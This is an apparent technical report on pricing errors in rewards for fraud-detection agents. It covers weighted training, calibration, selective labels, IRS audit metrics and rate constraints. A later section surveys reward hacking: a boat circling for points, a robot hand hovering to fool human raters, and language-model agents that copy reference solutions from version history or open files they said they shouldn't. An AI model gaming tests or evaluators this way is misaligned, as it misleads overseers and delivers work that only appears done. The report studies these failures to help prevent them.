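A payment agent needs far less information, because a single number, s, determines every trade-off between fraud and honest sales. It can also tolerate a larger pricing error when it separates frauds from honest payments more accurately, as the comparison of r = 0.2 with r = 0.5 showed. In Marklund and colleagues' model, by contrast, a more skilled agent has more outcomes to choose from, including more that score well for the wrong reasons.

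## Training with the weights or applying them afterwards

Once an owner has settled on the right dollar weight for each mistake, they can include the weights in the training objective, as every dollar-weighted reward does. Or they can train the system to estimate the probability of fraud without the weights, and use them only to set the cut-off for its decisions, which is called ex post thresholding. In a recent experiment with chest X-rays, training with the correct weights gave worse results than applying them afterwards, even on the weighted score it was meant to improve.

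### Pneumonia at 99 to 1

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained neural networks on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with a single disease or with no finding. Only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. Because missing pneumonia can be fatal, the researchers gave it 99 times the weight of any other diagnosis, in one of two ways:

1. Weighted training multiplied the penalty on each pneumonia image by 99 relative to the others.
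2. Ex post weighting trained the network without weights, then multiplied its predicted probability of pneumonia by 99 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1.

The researchers then measured the weighted loss of both methods on new images. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, multiplied by the weight, so lower is better. They also calculated the utility of the final diagnoses, which rewards correct answers using the same weights. They repeated the comparison for three other diseases and for two collections of everyday photographs, where they put the extra weight on the hardest class. The table gives averages over five runs.

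| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats (10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
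| Maple trees (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, ex post weighting had a lower loss than weighted training in all five runs and after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Its worst run had a loss of 0.755, compared with 0.796 for the best run of weighted training. Both methods did best within the first ten of 40 epochs, so longer training would not have closed the gap. But without the ex post adjustment, the unweighted networks did worse than the weighted ones.

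The gains in utility are less consistent. Better probabilities improved the final pneumonia diagnoses by about 6% but made no difference for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The evidence is weaker still for a payment system, because it has only two classes. In an earlier two-class experiment, three of the four researchers trained networks to separate pneumonia from everything else and found an effect that was statistically significant but economically small.

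### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between choosing and learning, both of which a loss function rewards. Choosing is turning what the network has learned into an output, and learning is finding patterns that separate one class from another. Heavy weights lead to the right choices but can weaken the reward for learning.

The argument is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose the patterns a model has learned imply a probability p of fraud, and the model outputs a number y. With weights w₁ for fraud and w₀ for honest payments, its expected loss is

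−w₁·p·log(y) − w₀·(1 − p)·log(1 − y)

which is lowest at

y = w₁p/(w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

With fraud weighted 99 to 1, a 1% chance of fraud produces an output of 50%. Blocking whenever the output exceeds 50% therefore means blocking whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1%, which is the break-even probability for these weights.

But the outputs for higher probabilities are squeezed together. A 10% chance of fraud gives an output of 92%, a 50% chance gives 99% and a 90% chance gives 99.9%. Because these outputs are so close, learning a pattern that tells the cases apart barely reduces the loss.

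The last two columns of the next table, calculated for this reference, show how much a new pattern would reduce the average loss. Each row starts with a group of payments that look alike to the model and supposes that the pattern would split the group in half. The weights are 1.98 and 0.02, which keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 and the average weight at 1.

| Chance of fraud before | Chance in each half afterwards | Reduction, no weights | Reduction, 99 to 1 |
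|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% and 90% | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0.5% and 9.5% | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.0050 | 0.0057 |

The weights cut the reward for the first pattern by a factor of about 20. This is partly appropriate, because an owner who blocks everything above 1% doesn't need to distinguish 10% from 90%. The second pattern is more worrying, because it would change decisions and the weights still remove more than half of its reward. The first pattern could also matter indirectly, if patterns that separate the easy cases help with the hard ones.

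It isn't certain that this happened to the X-ray networks. Roughly 190 training images showed pneumonia, and with a 99 to 1 weighting they carried nearly a quarter of the total weight (estimated from the published percentages), so chance features of a few images could have had a large influence. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They reject it because unweighted networks should then have outperformed weighted ones without any adjustment. That argument isn't conclusive, because an unadjusted network estimates the wrong quantity for a weighted test and can do worse however precise it is.

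### A general theorem, and when it fails

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, develops the argument into a theorem about two-class problems. It treats training as acquiring information, where sharper probabilities reduce the loss but require more data, computing time and model capacity. If weights reduce the benefit of sharpness but not the resources it requires, training will produce blurrier probabilities, closer to the base rate. An owner who can choose any cut-off never does better with blurrier probabilities, so the unweighted model is at least as good for every possible set of prices.

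This goes further than the X-ray experiment, which tested fixed weights. It also gives ex post thresholding a practical advantage, since a bank that changes the dollar cost it assigns to a false positive can move the cut-off instead of training a new model.

The theorem assumes that the two models' probabilities differ only in sharpness, so that one set is a blurred version of the other. It also assumes that the weights really do weaken the reward for learning, and Gans shows that this depends on their scale. Weights multiply the local reward for sharper probabilities by

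w₀w₁/(w₀(1 − p) + w₁p)

This factor stays at or below 1 for every p only if neither weight exceeds 1. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, it is below 1 only when the chance of fraud is above 1%. With 99 and 1, it never falls below 1. With those weights, every figure in the last column of the table would be 50 times as large, and weighting would strengthen the reward for all three patterns.

Autor and colleagues doubt that larger weights would help in practice, because engineers would offset them with a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training). Gans holds the cost of learning fixed, so the scale of the weights matters. Gans also proposes a check that takes the amount by which a model's calibrated probabilities exceed a cut-off, counting zero where they fall short, and averages it for each cut-off. If the theory applies, the unweighted model has the higher average at every cut-off. If the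 two models' averages, plotted against the cut-off, form curves that cross, blurring is not the right explanation.

The rule has an exception when people have to interpret the probabilities. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. If probabilities take effort to use, a cruder output with the preferences built in may work better. This hardly matters for software that blocks payments automatically. For fraud analysts, a designer could keep the unweighted model and display a plain recommendation.

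The same paper applies the comparison to chatbots, which developers often train to produce answers that a model of human ratings scores highly. This improves the answers if the ratings are accurate and the objective stays fixed. If priorities vary between users, selecting from a range of answers afterwards can work better.

### Weights that fade

Older research found that weights used in training may end up having almost no effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many images a network labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs most of the weightings were indistinguishable from no weighting. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78%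 of models that differed only in their random starting point.

Weights influence which training examples a model gets wrong when it can't get them all right, but a large enough network can classify every one correctly. Earlier theory had shown that in simple linear networks, the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, whatever their weights. Byrd and Lipton saw similar behaviour in more realistic networks, including a language model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases.

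L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The effective price of a false positive then depends on technical settings that have nothing to do with money, which is awkward for an owner.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps, partly because they affect the margin between the classes. The weights in the pneumonia experiment had evidently not faded, since they beat unweighted training without the adjustment. Fading also seems unlikely in a network as small as eBay's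 first agent, which could hardly fit two million payments perfectly.

### Costs that vary by payment

Unlike X-ray weights, which depend only on the diagnosis, the cost of missing a fraud depends on the size of the payment. The best evidence for including such costs in training comes from *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020). Both this paper and *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* charge a fixed sum c for every alert and the full amount x for every missed fraud, so an alert breaks even when the probability of fraud is c/x.

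Two standard methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting, have been adapted to minimise expected cost directly. For a model with output s, the expected cost of a payment is s·c + (1 − s)·x if it is fraudulent and s·c if it is honest, where c is the cost of blocking a payment and x is the loss from letting a fraudulent one through. An agent that blocks with probability s would have the same expected cost, so minimising it comes close to training on a dollar-weighted reward.

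Cost-trained logistic regression and boosting did better than the ordinary versions on both datasets, although the ordinary versions used the same payment-by-payment cut-offs. On a public set of European card payments, cost training reduced the average total cost by €2,006 for logistic regression and €169 for boosting. On a bank's own data, it saved €0.62 per transfer for logistic regression and €3.25 for boosting.

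Training with the costs may not explain all of the improvement. The cut-offs rely on a model's outputs being accurate probabilities, so poor calibration in the ordinary versions could account for some of the difference. The cost-trained logistic regression also included a penalty on complexity that the ordinary one lacked. It needed this penalty because very different parameters gave almost the same cost, which made the best solution unstable.

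A broader comparison, by a team including three of the same researchers, found the opposite. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) tested several training losses and decision rules on nine datasets from different fields. The choice of decision rule generally mattered more than the choice of loss, and using costs in both training and the decision was generally no better than using them only in the decision.

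*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* also reports mixed results. Weighting training examples by their cost reduced the cost-weighted error by 14.5% on photographs of injured turkeys, but raised it by 6.6% on photographs of plants. It made little difference for toxic comments and high blood pressure. It reduced the error by 20% on artificial data whose costs were almost entirely predictable from the inputs. The paper tentatively suggests that weighting helps when a model can predict the costs from its inputs. If so, weighting should help with payment fraud, since the amount is one of the inputs.

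An owner who trains with weights should not apply them again when setting the cut-off. If a model trained with fraud weighted 99 to 1 blocks every payment with an output above 1%, it blocks every payment with more than about a 0.01% chance of fraud.

Estimating first and deciding later can also fail badly when a decision combines several predictions. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* constructs cases where this two-step method is worse by an arbitrarily large factor, and others where it is optimal. The failures come from correlation between the predicted quantities. In an invented example, 10% of payments are fraudulent, and each fraud leads to $1,000 of further losses while honest payments lead to none. One model correctly predicts a 10% chance of fraud, and another correctly predicts an average further loss of $100. Multiplying the two gives $10, but the true expected loss is $100.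 Predicting the loss given fraud, or the expected loss itself, would fix the error in this example.

*Operational decision-making with machine learning and causal inference* proposes training a model to rank cases in a way that accounts for the limited number a team can investigate.

### Calibration

Thresholding after training requires calibrated probabilities. Among payments with a predicted 2% chance of fraud, about 2% should turn out to be fraudulent. If the true share is 0.5%, a system with a 1% cut-off will block them all, even though their actual risk is below the cut-off. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) argues that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when probabilities are poorly calibrated. Its other criticism is that these thresholds force a decision on every case, when the system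 could send uncertain ones to a person.

Common ways of handling rare frauds can make calibration worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that, in models built from many decision trees, changing the mix of training cases, for instance by adding artificial examples of the rare class, significantly increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Class weights changed the gap only slightly, to 0.058. Correcting the model's scores afterwards, by fitting a rising curve from the scores to the observed frequencies on data held back from training, reduced the gap by 66%.

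An average gap of 0.058 is nearly six percentage points, or almost six times a cut-off of 1%. An owner with a low break-even probability therefore needs to check calibration near the cut-off, where there may be few frauds to check it with.

### Decisions that change what comes next

Autor and colleagues leave sequential decisions, which a payment agent often makes, out of their analysis. Suppose a $5 payment has a 10% chance of coming from a stolen card, and checking it costs $10. Judged alone, the payment is never worth checking. But if the thief will next try a $500 purchase, which the system would miss half the time, passing the first payment adds an expected loss of $25. The check is then worthwhile if it stops the card from being used again.

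This decision depends on the consequences of each action as well as the probability that the $5 payment is fraudulent. Those consequences depend on the system's own later behaviour. If it caught 90% of the $500 purchases, the added loss would fall to $5 and the check would no longer pay for itself. The two checkpoints in eBay's system are linked in the same way.

An owner can still train a model without prices to predict the consequences of each action, then use the prices to plan. But that model has to be accurate for actions the old system seldom took. Training an agent directly on the reward requires no such model, though the owner has to fix the prices before training starts.

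## Checking what the agent can influence besides its own accuracy

An agent trained on recorded payments can change only its own decisions. It can't affect which payments arrive, their order, or whether each one is fraudulent. In live use, the agent's decisions affect which outcomes the owner learns, which payments arrive next and how large they are. All of these affect the reward, so an agent could raise its score without getting better at telling fraud from honest payments.

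Designers easily overlook what an agent can influence besides its own accuracy. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) notes that people often assume an agent's actions can't affect its task specification. That assumption is true in a closed simulator but not in the real world.

### Labels that depend on the decision

A blocked payment can't produce a chargeback, so its true status stays unknown. This is the problem of selective labels, which the random tax audits avoided. The owner needs a rule for scoring blocked payments, and that rule can matter more than the dollar weights.

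Suppose an agent blocks $10,000 of payments, of which $3,000 are fraudulent, and its reward is $TP minus $FP.

| How the owner scores a blocked payment | Recorded score | Policy with the highest recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| as fraud | +10,000 | block everything |
| as honest | −10,000 | pass everything |
| not at all | 0 | every policy ties |
| by the agent's own estimate, here 60% fraud | +2,000 | block whatever the agent rates above 50% |
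| by the truth | −4,000 | block whatever really is above 50% |

If every blocked payment is scored as fraud, the agent's mistaken blocks count as correct. Scoring them with the agent's own fraud estimates is safer only if those estimates are accurate. If the agent wrongly estimates that some kind of payment is 60% likely to be fraud, it will block all such payments and never receive the evidence that would correct the estimate.

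Leaving blocked payments out of the score does less damage under some rewards. With the bank-margin weights (a = c = 1, b = d = 0.02), a passed payment still gains 2% of its value if it is honest and loses its full value if it is fraudulent. Passing therefore beats a score of zero only when the chance of fraud is below 1.96%, the same break-even probability as before.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of what happens when a bank treats its own rejections as confirmed fraud, which the paper describes as common practice. The researchers used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a model, added the applications it flagged to the training data as frauds, and trained the next model a month later. Each time, they set the cut-off so that the model appeared to flag 5% of honest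 applicants. Over four rounds, the true share of honest older applicants flagged rose from 8% to 30%, while the bank would still have believed it was 5%.

The labels deteriorate fast because honest applicants far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches half of those but also flags 5% of honest applicants. It flags 500 frauds and 4,950 honest people. The 500 missed frauds come to light later, so the next model learns from 5,950 applicants labelled as fraudulent, 83% of whom are honest. The same false labels enter the data used to set the cut-off, so flagging a similar honest person counts as a success there.

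The difference between the true rates of older and younger applicants still tended to widen when each group had its own cut-off. Discarding old data brought the believed and true rates closer together but made the difference between the age groups larger. Learning from labels that earlier models had produced was enough to cause this, without the models exploiting anything.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. A common correction gives extra weight to labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones, but if the old system blocked every payment of a certain kind, there are no similar labeled payments to reweight. They instead propose using cases where experts decide consistently. For payments, this could mean treating a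 block as correct if nearly every reviewer would have made it, which works unless the reviewers share a mistake.

The problem is more severe in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* (2026) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. The paper applies ordinary accuracy measures to patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates of what would have happened.

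Passed cases can carry wrong labels too. Pombal and colleagues assume that an application the bank accepts eventually reveals its true status. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) points out that this assumption fails in audit data, because the case may never have been audited, or the audit may have missed the fraud. If audits and checks confirm 60% of frauds, a recorded fraud rate of 3% means a true rate of 5%. That correction assumes every fraud is equally likely to be confirmed, which a selective audit policy makes unlikely.

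### Unanswered letters counted as successful audits

The IRS division for refundable tax credits audits people by letter, usually before it pays the refund. If someone doesn't reply or sends too little evidence, the agency withholds the money and records a "change" to the return, just as if it had proved an error. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes this practice in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen by the division's main automated system ended without a reply.

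The agency judges that system mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that yield no extra revenue. Its planners also use a forecasting tool to choose the mix of audits, and in recent years they have set it to maximise "dollars protected and assessed". Both measures improve when taxpayers don't respond. The following invented example compares two ways of choosing 100 returns, assuming that every change saves $4,000.

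| | Selection A | Selection B |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 30 | 60 |
| Reply, error confirmed | 56 | 28 |
| Reply, no error | 14 | 12 |
| Reported no-change rate | 14% | 12% |
| No-change rate among those who replied | 20% | 30% |
| Dollars recorded as saved | $344,000 | $352,000 |
| Dollars saved through confirmed errors | $224,000 | $112,000 |

Selection B looks better than A on both official measures, although it yields half as many confirmed errors. It catches more true errors than A only if over 93% of the people who stayed silent were not entitled to the money.

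The IRS has some evidence for counting a failure to reply as an error. Officials told GAO that past research hadn't indicated that large numbers of taxpayers who didn't reply were eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, though they accepted that some probably were. People may fail to reply because they have moved, read little English or have no bank records to send. The agency's research found that Black taxpayers were more likely not to reply, but officials estimated that counting these cases as errors overstates the error rate to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others.

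In 2024 the IRS replaced its old scoring model with a modern machine learning model. In the pilot, the new model had a lower no-change rate, but it also selected a high share of default audits, which closed without a reply or without sufficient evidence. This could be because the model had learned to find people who don't answer, or because people with invalid claims tend not to answer. GAO doesn't publish the pilot's figures, and nobody has shown that the counting rule improved the model's results at taxpayers' expense. The IRS said it planned to compare pilot models with and without the data from unanswered audits.

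GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all audits, excluding all default audits, and excluding only the defaults where the taxpayer never replied. In the example, this would immediately expose Selection B. The agency agreed and said in January 2025 that it planned to use all three rates at a review that June. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### Savings that grow with every retry

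Suppose a thief wants $500 of goods and tries the same stolen card five times. An agent that blocks every attempt adds $2,500 to $TP, though the theft would have cost only $500. The agent could also refuse $2,000 of legitimate payments and still score 500, the same as an agent that blocked the thief once and made no errors.

Honest customers also retry, which inflates $FP. Suppose thieves try five times on average and honest customers twice. If the reward counts the whole sequence, blocking a fraud adds five times the payment amount to $TP, and blocking an honest payment adds twice the amount to $FP. Under $TP minus $FP, the break-even probability of fraud then falls from 50% to 2/7, or 29%, even though the owner hasn't changed the weights.

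How much this happens depends on what the owner counts. UK Finance counts fraud cases by the number of cards or accounts, so five purchases on one card would count as one case. A dollar total has no such limit unless someone removes the repeats.

Official savings figures can fall sharply when checked, for reasons other than retries. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, screens claims with a Fraud Prevention System. In *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) certified $133.2 million of adjusted savings for the system's third year. Adjusted savings are the amounts the program could reasonably expect to prevent or recover. HME News' *OIG certifies CMS's fraud savings* gives the unadjusted figure as $454 million and reports a return of $2.84 for each dollar spent,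 which would have been about $9.70 using unadjusted savings. A later HHS OIG review found that adjusted savings from repayment demands and law enforcement referrals were only about 10% of the amount first identified.

An agent rewarded for identified savings would therefore receive about ten times too much credit for these two kinds of action. In the earlier ROC example, a pricing error of that size turned the true gain negative.

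### Credit for fraud that the agent allowed to grow

A reward for catching fraud and an equal penalty for missing it stop being interchangeable once the agent can affect the total amount of fraud. Let F be all the fraud that thieves attempt, in dollars, so that $TP = F − $FN. The two fraud terms of the general reward then become

a·$TP − c·$FN = a·F − (a + c)·$FN

If a is above zero, the agent gains whenever F rises, provided it catches enough of the extra fraud.

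The thief in the earlier example tests a stolen card with a $5 purchase before trying to spend $500. If the agent blocks the test, the thief throws the card away. The table gives the expected reward when the agent would catch the $500 purchase 50% or 90% of the time.

| Weights | Block the test | Pass the test, catch 50% later | Pass the test, catch 90% later |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 0 | 5 | 250 | 450 |
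| a = 1, c = 1 | 5 | −5 | 395 |
| a = 0, c = 1 | 0 | −255 | −55 |

Only the last row matches the money the bank loses. With a = 1 and c = 0, as in $TP minus $FP, the agent gets far more reward for letting the thief continue than for stopping the theft at $5. An equal penalty for missed fraud removes this incentive for a mediocre detector but not for a good one, so greater accuracy strengthens the incentive to let the theft continue.

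All of this follows from the formula, not from any observed system. An agent could learn the trick only if training gave it credit for later rewards and exposed it to the real consequences of its actions. eBay's agents trained on records of past payments, so their decision about the $5 purchase couldn't affect whether the $500 purchase appeared. The risk begins when an owner trains an agent on live traffic. It can also arise if the owner tries several agents in live use and keeps the one with the highest $TP, because that selects for the same behaviour even if no agent has learned it.

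An agent can also improve its score by driving away the customers it misjudges. If an honest customer tries to spend $100 a month and the agent wrongly refuses every time, $FP grows by $1,200 over a year. If the customer leaves after the first refusal, $FP grows by only $100.

### People who adapt to the classifier

Thieves change their behaviour when a bank changes its rules. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects respond in this way. It is a branch of performative prediction, which covers predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

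Elkan's bank example shows how a reward can encourage such a response. The bank's flat $20 sums make it more tolerant of risk on small payments than on large ones. If every payment a thief makes looks 10% likely to be fraudulent, the bank will refuse a single payment of $5,000 but approve a hundred payments of $50, which add up to the same loss, unless the run of small payments itself raises suspicion. A purely proportional reward doesn't let the thief gain by splitting payments in this way, though an agent that learned mainly from large frauds may still be worse at recognising small ones.

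Pombal and colleagues simulated fraudsters adapting by adding two artificial features to their account applications. These features helped to identify fraud in one group of applicants during training but became useless afterwards. The 50 models they trained relied heavily on these features and neglected weaker but more durable patterns in the real data. The models that looked best before the change were neither the most accurate nor the fairest after it. Because the researchers imposed the adaptation themselves, the experiment measures the damage it could do but not how often it happens.

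In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, Mead, Lewris and colleagues simulated a thief who learns from experience. The thief paid $50 for each stolen card and then made up to five purchases, gaining $5 for each small one and $50 for each large one until the bank shut off the card. The bank's classifier was a simple model built from a financial institution's real card records. When the classifier's cut-off was fixed, the thief learned the best sequence of purchases fairly quickly, within 200 cards. When the bank moved the cut-off every 64, 32 or 16 cards, the thief captured progressively less of the available money. Moving it more often than every 16 cards brought the bank little further benefit.

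Moving the cut-off means the bank spends part of its time away from the setting that best balances blocking fraud against allowing honest sales, and this simulation leaves out the resulting losses.

### Agents that found the loophole

The fraud and audit studies cited so far don't document a trained agent exploiting its dollar weights through any of these routes. Most could not have, because they tested their models on recorded cases. The IRS pilot comes closest. The evidence that agents find such loopholes comes from games, simulators and, more recently, language models.

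The best-known example is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI describes in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent was trained on the game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. It found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit, and circled there indefinitely. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. Blocking the same $500 five times offers similar repeat credit when a thief keeps retrying.

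The boat is one of about 60 cases that Krakovna and colleagues had collected by 2020. In another, which has more in common with selective labels, human evaluators judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have grasped it, which improved the labels without improving the grasping.

Collections like this show what can happen but not how often. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran a more systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of increasing size, and for some tasks also varied training time or the precision of the agents' actions and observations. In five of the nine settings, more capable agents earned a lower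 true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden once agents reached a certain size.

One traffic reward used average car speed instead of average commuting time. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped car stuck on the ramp.

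The type of flaw seemed to matter. Three of the four rewards that replaced or omitted part of the goal lowered the true reward, as did the only one that measured it in too small an area. Of the four that gave the right quantities the wrong weights, only one lowered the true reward. That is mildly reassuring for an owner whose dollar weight is imprecise, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate. The paper also reports that longer training eventually harmed the true reward in the Atari game with a wrong weight, though its summary of results by model size counts that setting as harmless.

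### Language models that work around their tests

Language-model agents can run commands and edit files, so they have many more ways to influence a score than an agent that can only block or pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of reward hacking. The lowest is amplifying superficial features, such as length, and the highest is altering the tests, tools or logs through which people observe the work.

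*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments in ten categories and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. An agent asked to locate a photograph from visual clues, for example, could find a file with the coordinates. Averaged over the categories, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next command. Telling agents to do their own work or not to cheat often lowered the rate substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

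Those opportunities were artificial, but agents also exploit unplanned ones. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined how agents had passed existing tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, they counted the passed tasks on which an agent had deliberately exploited the test, most often by finding the reference solution in the project's version history.

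| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These comparisons are descriptive because the models ran under different conditions. But the recent fall is large, and it isn't only because the newer models passed fewer of the exploitable tasks. Fable 5 had a rate of 67% even on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

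The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of work. In *CheatBench*, GPT-6 Astra also scored 0% on software repairs and Fable 5.1 scored 10%, close to the results on SWE-Bench Pro, but they averaged 47% and 46% over all ten categories. An owner who closes one loophole, or trains an agent not to use it, has learned little about the others. Luo and colleagues found the same when they repaired tests. Blocking the recorded route to the protected answer sometimes left another one open.

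Two further comparisons suggest why agents behave this way, though neither isolates the cause. Luo and colleagues cite figures from the evaluation group METR showing that OpenAI's o3 model had a reward hacking rate of 30.4% on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring function in the first set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with additional reinforcement learning. It also warns against pooling rates from different tests, because each rate depends on the opportunities for exploits in that test.

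The closest evidence for fraud detection comes from *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built predictive models from tables of data. Each table contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one. Across seven agents, judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

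The most common shortcut, used in 82.5% of runs on that task, was to look up an entity, such as a user or device, that appeared in both the training and the test data. Payment records allow the same shortcut, since one card can appear in both sets. An agent asked to build a fraud model could score well by memorising which cards had been stolen, but the model would be of little use against a card it had never seen.

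## Limiting the agent with constraints

An owner who doesn't fully trust a reward can restrict how the agent pursues it. The owner can limit outcomes, for example by capping the share of legitimate transaction dollars the agent may block, or limit how far the agent's behaviour may move from that of a policy the owner already trusts.

### Caps, floors and budgets

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) shows that many limits on results are rate constraints. A rate constraint bounds the share of cases in some set of data that a classifier labels positive or negative, or a weighted sum of such shares. Examples are a cap on the false-positive rate, a limit of 1% on the share of payments the system blocks, and a requirement to catch 80% of the fraud in every country.

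The researchers, most of them at Google, found such limits easier to set than penalties. A constraint like "catch 80% of the fraud in India" means the same thing however many other constraints the system has, while the effect of a penalty depends on all the other penalties.

Neyman-Pearson classification minimises one error rate while keeping the other below a limit. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of minimising false positives while missing at most 10% of positives. A bank might instead limit false positives, stopping as much fraud as possible while blocking at most 2% of legitimate payments by value. The best policy is then to rank payments by likelihood ratio and block from the top until the cap is reached.

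A cap still implies a cost ratio k, which is the slope of the ROC curve where the agent stops. The next table gives k for the earlier example curve, TPR = FPR^0.2.

| Cap on honest money blocked | Fraud stopped | Implied k, 1% of money is fraud | Implied k, fraud eight times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 55% | 0.022 | 0.003 |

An owner who thinks k is 0.05 would accept a 2% cap in normal times, but not if fraud became much rarer. An agent rewarded only for stopping fraud has no reason to stay below the cap, so it blocks the full 2% even when there is little fraud to find. Keeping a penalty for false positives in the reward, along with the cap, prevents this.

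Selective labels make some limits hard to enforce in live use. An owner can check a limit on the number of blocked payments by counting them, but can't check a precision floor that way. If the owner scores every blocked payment as fraud, the recorded precision is always 100% and the floor never restrains the agent.

### A price that adjusts itself

A Lagrange multiplier is a price that rises during training while the agent breaks a limit and falls while it has room to spare. To stop as much fraud as possible with a false-positive rate of at most 2%, the agent maximises

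TPR − λ·(FPR − 0.02)

where λ is the multiplier. Apart from a constant, this is the gain TPR − s·FPR from the earlier ROC calculations, with λ in place of the price s. On the example curve, an agent facing λ = 1 blocks 13.4% of honest money, so λ rises. At λ = 6 it blocks 1.4%, so λ falls. It settles at about 4.57, where the agent blocks exactly 2%.

The method also works for a series of decisions. In a constrained decision process, an agent maximises one expected total while keeping other expected totals within limits. Subtracting λ times the limited quantity from the reward at each step turns this into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, except that the reward changes as λ is adjusted. A system with two checkpoints could cap the total honest money blocked across both, and the agent would learn how to divide that allowance between them.

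With neural networks, the multiplier λ may never settle. The earlier agent, for example, has two workable settings. The cautious one blocks 2% of honest money and 45% of fraud, and the aggressive one blocks 30% of honest money and 80% of fraud. If the cap on blocked honest money is 10%, the agent chooses the cautious setting whenever λ is above 1.25, which meets the cap and lowers λ. Whenever λ is below 1.25, it chooses the aggressive setting, which breaks the cap and raises λ. The agent therefore switches between the two settings indefinitely.

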